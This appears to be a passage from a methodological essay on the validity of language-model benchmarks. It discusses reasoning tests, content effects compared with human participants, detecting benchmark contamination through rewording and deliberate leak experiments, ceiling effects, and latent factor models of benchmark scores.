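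Explanations like these could excuse any failure, so researchers need to test them by removing the suspected obstacle. Jiang and Zhai (2026) did this for limited computation in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They gave GPT-5.4 shuffled comparisons, such as "Amy is in front of Bob", describing a line of 4 to 1,024 people, and asked whether the person at one end was in front of the person at the other. On the same prompts, the model was right 77.1% of the time with reasoning turned off, 97.7% with low reasoning effort and 99.9% with high effort. A researcher who had tested it only with reasoning off might have concluded that the model often could not apply the idea of order.

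Jiang and Zhai set a much stricter standard, counting a model as competent only if it is right at every length and in every equivalent wording. GPT-5.4 did not meet this standard even with high effort. With 2,048 people, it scored 94.0% on the original wording and 65.0% when some comparisons were reversed, as in "Bob is behind Amy". Jiang and Zhai also presented these longest problems differently, so length may not be the only cause of the errors. The standard is useful for finding where a model stops being reliable, but it is too strict as a definition of ability, because a person reading 2,047 comparisons would probably make mistakes too.

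### People also reason worse about some content

Psychologists have long known that people's logic depends on what they are reasoning about. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, tested whether the same is true of language models. They wrote new problems with the same logic but different content. Some fitted common beliefs, some contradicted them, and some used nonsense words, as in "kleegs are smaller than feps". A later version added a direct comparison between five models and two groups of online participants in the UK, one of 625 people and the other of 360.

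The easiest task required simple inferences. For example, if puddles are bigger than seas, then seas are smaller than puddles. People and models both did well, and content had no significant effect on accuracy.

In the next task, the people and all five models judged whether arguments were valid. For example, if all students read and some readers write essays, it does not follow that some students write essays. Likewise, if all students read and some readers are professors, it does not follow that some students are professors. People are much more likely to accept the conclusion about essays, because it is believable. Both the people in the study and all five models were more accurate when belief and logic supported the same answer.

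The hardest task was the Wason selection task, a card puzzle from the 1960s. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with D on one side has 3 on the other. To test the rule, you have to turn over D and 7, but most people choose D and 3. They do much better when each card shows a person's drink or age and the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21. In the study, everyone had to choose exactly two cards, so guessing would be right one time in six. Overall, people did not do significantly better than that, although the slowest 15% did on realistic rules only. The models generally did better than people. They also did better on realistic rules, although the difference was only marginally significant for two of the five models.

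A drop in score on unfamiliar content does not prove that a model cannot reason, since people do worse on such content too. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that abstract reasoning may be a matter of degree in both people and models. There is some evidence that models have a logical ability despite their content bias. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes research that found mechanisms inside language models for reasoning independently of content, though these were entangled with knowledge about the world.

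A critic could reply that neither people nor models reason well on these problems, and a newer study gives this some support. Abe, Ozeki and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave nine open models 80 card problems about obligations, such as "If blood is spilled, the nurse must wear gloves", and 80 with arbitrary rules. Every model did better on the obligations, by 5 to 45 points. GPT-OSS-120B, for example, scored 100% on these and 70% on the arbitrary rules. But many errors fitted a crude form of word matching that people also use, in which they pick the cards named in the rule and overlook the word "not". Picking the 3 this way is wrong for "if D, then 3" but happens to be correct for "if D, then not 3". On the obligations, GPT-OSS-20B chose the right card for the second half of the rule 48% of the time when that half had no "not"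 and 93% when it did.

Belief may have little effect on the strongest models' accuracy. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2025) tested 14 models on 160 arguments. On average, accuracy was 10.8 points higher when logic and belief agreed than when they conflicted. The gap was under two points for four of the best models, but 46.9 points for Llama 3.2 3B.

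The large gaps are hard to interpret because the paper counts nonsense conclusions as unbelievable. Its totals suggest that a model that called every argument invalid would score 78% when logic and belief agreed and 26% when they conflicted. That 52-point gap would look like belief bias, even though the model's answers didn't depend on the arguments' content. Llama 3.2 3B rejected about 84% of the valid arguments, so its gap may mostly reflect a tendency to answer "invalid". The small gaps are better evidence, since those four models scored above 97% on both kinds of argument.

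Whether models fail in the same way as people also depends on how the prompt is changed. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) altered one word in everyday problems about cause and effect so that the correct answer changed, and people and models failed in similar ways. In *The Riddle Riddle*, the 100 adults did better on the literal lookalikes than on the riddles, while the models did worse. Saying that people make the same mistakes is therefore a good defense of a model only if researchers have given people the same items.

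### Testing whether rewording can expose recall

A model can keep its score on reworded questions because it still recognizes them. The reciter in the table of five solvers was assumed to do this. *CleanScore* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) measured how much it happens in real models.

They began with an ordinary test for memorized wording. They sampled 200 problems from GSM8K and 200 from ARC-Challenge and had a language model rewrite each one twice. The arithmetic rewrites had new names and sentences but kept every number and the answer. The science rewrites reworded the question but kept the answer options. For each problem, the public-form advantage is the score on the original, 0 or 1, minus the average score on the two rewrites. A model that solves the original baker problem but only one of its rewrites has an advantage of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

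An advantage might appear just because the rewrites are clumsier than the originals:

observed advantage = effect of having seen the original + ordinary effect of rewriting

To estimate the last term, Opoku and Banahene wrote a private control bank of 60 arithmetic and 40 science problems, each with two rewrites. No model could have seen these problems, so any score gap between the originals and the rewrites had to come from the rewriting or from chance. The researchers also allowed the ordinary effect of rewriting to differ by up to two points between the control bank and the benchmark.

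The researchers tested five open models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Averaged over each set of 200 problems, the advantages ranged from −2.5 to +4.5 points, and none met their rule for claiming an effect of exposure. This is weak reassurance, because in simulations the rule detected a true ten-point advantage in only 5% of tests on GSM8K and 11% on ARC. For Phi-3-mini on arithmetic, subtracting the 0.8-point control gap from the 1.8-point advantage leaves about one point for exposure, but the small control bank made the uncertainty interval more than 20 points wide. A simpler rule that ignored the control bank detected the ten-point advantage in at least 95% of simulated tests, but it cannot distinguish exposure from clumsy rewriting.

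A stable score can also be badly wrong. Qwen2.5-7B first scored 71.0% on the original arithmetic problems and 71.5% on the rewrites. Many of its replies had reached the 320-token limit, and it often put its answers in a format that the grading program did not expect. After the researchers fixed both problems, it scored 93.0% and 93.8%, about 22 points higher on each set.

### Leaking the questions on purpose

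Opoku and Banahene then deliberately leaked questions to four small models, with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. They trained the models on 1,000 records that included the original wording of 100 of the 200 arithmetic problems. They left out the other 100 for comparison, because this kind of training can lower a model's scores on everything. In the first run with Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy rose by about 15 points on the leaked problems and fell by nine on the others. The leak therefore raised accuracy by about 24 points relative to the problems left out.

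The researchers trained each model four times. The table shows the average gain from the leak, in points.

| Model | Gain on the leaked wording | Gain on unseen rewrites | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 24.3 | 15.4 | 8.9 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 12.5 | 4.0 | 8.5 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 46.0 | 36.1 | 9.9 |
| StableLM-2-1.6B | 18.0 | 21.3 | −3.3 |
| Average | 25.2 | 19.2 | 6.0 |

A test that compares originals with rewrites can detect only the last column. Suppose a model would have scored 50% without the leak. With the average gains, it scores about 75% on the originals and 69% on the rewrites. The test shows a six-point advantage, and a researcher might take 69% as the model's true score, which is still 19 points too high. The gain on the rewrites cancels out in the subtraction, so the share of the leak that the test misses is

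19.2 / 25.2 = 76%

The 95% interval for this share runs from 50% to 113%. A share above 100% means the leak helped more with the rewrites than with the wording the model had seen, as it did for StableLM. A rewording test of StableLM would have shown a small disadvantage on the original wording, even though the leak had added 18 points to its score.

OLMo's gain is hard to compare with the others because in one run the model lost 34 points on the problems left out. Much of its 46-point gain therefore reflects abilities it kept on the leaked problems but lost on the others. Excluding OLMo only lowers the missed share from 76% to about 74%, so the result doesn't depend on that model. But the share varies greatly, from about a third of the gain for SmolLM2 to more than the whole gain for StableLM. The models were also small, and the leak was deliberate and concentrated, so the 76% may be far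 off for a large model whose ordinary training data included a benchmark. The more general finding, that rewording can miss a large part of a leak, is better supported.

Other tests could detect the part that rewording misses. The rewrites kept every number, so a model could recognize 4, 6 and 9 and answer 15. It may also have learned from the leak how to solve the problem. Changing the numbers would help distinguish recall from a learned method, since a remembered 15 would be wrong for 5 trays, but Opoku and Banahene did not try this.

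On the science questions, a leak was even harder to detect. The researchers trained StableLM on questions followed by the text of the correct option. Its accuracy rose by 49 points on the original questions and 51 on the rewrites, so comparing the two would not have revealed the leak. The rewrites kept the options word for word, so the model could recognize the correct one. When the researchers reworded the options as well, the leak still added about 20 points on average over four training runs. The same training without leaked questions changed accuracy by at most two points, so the training alone does not explain these gains.

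### When a score has little room to change

After the science leak, StableLM answered all 100 leaked questions correctly in their original wording and 98 when they were reworded. The leak might have raised the score on the original wording further if that score had not already reached the maximum. This is a ceiling effect, in which scores are too close to the maximum to differ much.

When accuracy is near its ceiling, researchers can sometimes still detect an effect by measuring something else. In Lampinen and colleagues' easy task, content did not significantly affect accuracy, but the models were less confident when the correct answer contradicted common beliefs. Longer problems can also help. On Jiang and Zhai's lines of people, GPT-4.1 averaged 98.3% with four people and 73.1% with 1,024. The two wordings got the same verdict on 97.5% of the problems with four people, and on only 67.3%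 with 1,024. But a longer problem does not always require more reasoning. The question was about the two people at the ends, so a single comparison that mentions one of them is enough to answer it.

A model's answers to two versions of a question can also match because it tends to give the same answer to every question. A model that answered "yes" 90% of the time, regardless of the question, would give matching answers on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of pairs. Jiang and Zhai corrected for this and found that Qwen3.5-9B's answers matched no more often than its overall tendency to answer "yes" or "no" would predict. Researchers therefore need to report how often a model is right on both versions as well as how often its answers match.

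A strong model may be able both to recall an answer and to work it out. If it could solve 95% of a benchmark's problems without having seen them, a leak can raise its score by at most five points, so the score would still be a fairly accurate measure of its ability even if it had memorized every problem. Evidence of recall therefore doesn't show that the model couldn't have solved the problems. To find out whether it could, researchers have to change the problems' numbers or structure.

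A famous problem may still be familiar to a model when its contents are changed. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) reports that current models solve the card task far more often than individual people do, even when the cards have new contents. The models are therefore probably not just reciting an answer about D and 7, but they may still know from training that this type of puzzle calls for the card that meets the condition and the card that breaks the rule.

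### The same items in different models and uses

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains why a test that works for people may not work for a model. People misunderstand a concept in a limited number of ways, so a few well-chosen questions can show whether someone has understood it. A model may misunderstand it in ways that no person would and still answer those questions correctly. The models it tested defined concepts almost perfectly but often had trouble applying them.

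GSM8K depends on a similar assumption. A child who solves most of its 1,319 test problems has almost certainly not memorized them, but a model may have. Opoku and Banahene's experiment shows this within a single model, since the same 100 problems tested something different after the leak. In MATH-Perturb, small edits to the problems lowered MetaMath-13B's score by more than half but did not change o1-mini's, so the original problems were better evidence of reasoning in o1-mini. Even a score on answer options alone can mean different things, because one model may infer the missing question while another follows a clue in the options.

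The intended use also matters. A model that answers questions about Hausa grammar from memory is fine for a student of Hausa, who only needs correct answers, but that memory won't help a linguist analyze a language that nobody has described.

A claim that a benchmark is valid therefore has to specify the model and what someone wants to conclude from the score or do with it. Evidence about one model may apply to another, but researchers need a reason to expect this, such as similar training data and similar responses to the same changes.

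### What correlations between benchmarks can add

Besides changing prompts, researchers can study construct validity by comparing the scores of many models on many benchmarks, as Kearns does. If two benchmarks both measure mathematical reasoning, models that do well on one should tend to do well on the other (convergent validity). Their scores should also correlate more with each other than with scores on a history quiz (discriminant validity). Without that difference, the scores might reflect only a general tendency to do well on benchmarks.

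A latent factor model expresses this idea as an equation for each language model:

*x* = *Lf* + *e*

Here *x* is the list of benchmark scores, *f* is a shorter list of unobserved abilities, and *e* is error. The loadings in table *L* measure how strongly each benchmark depends on each ability. If two mathematics benchmarks had loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 on one ability and the history quiz had a loading of 0.1, that would support treating the ability as specific to mathematics, whereas loadings near 0.8 on all three would not.

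Larger language models tend to do better on almost everything, so scores on even unrelated benchmarks correlate. Kearns describes an earlier analysis of 591 models in which one general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation in scores. In another analysis, of 29 models, the factor that explained the most variation correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of model size. Such a factor may mostly measure size.

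Kearns therefore developed the structured capabilities model, in which a language model's size helps predict its abilities, and those abilities predict its scores with some error. On results from a public leaderboard, it removed the dominant factor that seemed to represent size, and it fitted the data better than ordinary factor models after a penalty for complexity. It also predicted scores on benchmarks outside the original set more accurately than a method based only on scaling laws, which are formulas that relate performance to size.

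Correlations between scores on different tests can show whether a score predicts performance on other tasks. Changing prompts is not enough to show this, because a model might solve every version of the baker problem and still fill out a tax return incorrectly. Correlations can also show whether "mathematical reasoning" is one ability or several, and researchers can calculate them from existing scores without running any models.

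But correlations cannot show how a model reached its answers. Kearns argues that combining many benchmarks should reduce the effect of flaws in any one of them, which works if the flaws are unrelated. If some developers trained their models on all the public mathematics benchmarks, those models' scores would rise together, and recall would look like convergent validity. The equation also uses the same loadings for every model, so it assumes that a benchmark measures the same thing in all of them. This assumption fails for the leaked problems.

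The two methods would be more useful together. Researchers could test many models on both the original problems and versions with new numbers or a new structure, then see which scores better predict performance on unpublished mathematics problems. If scores on the altered versions are better predictors, the original scores probably partly reflected something other than mathematical ability, such as recall. If both predict equally well, the changes may have made the problems harder without making them a better test.
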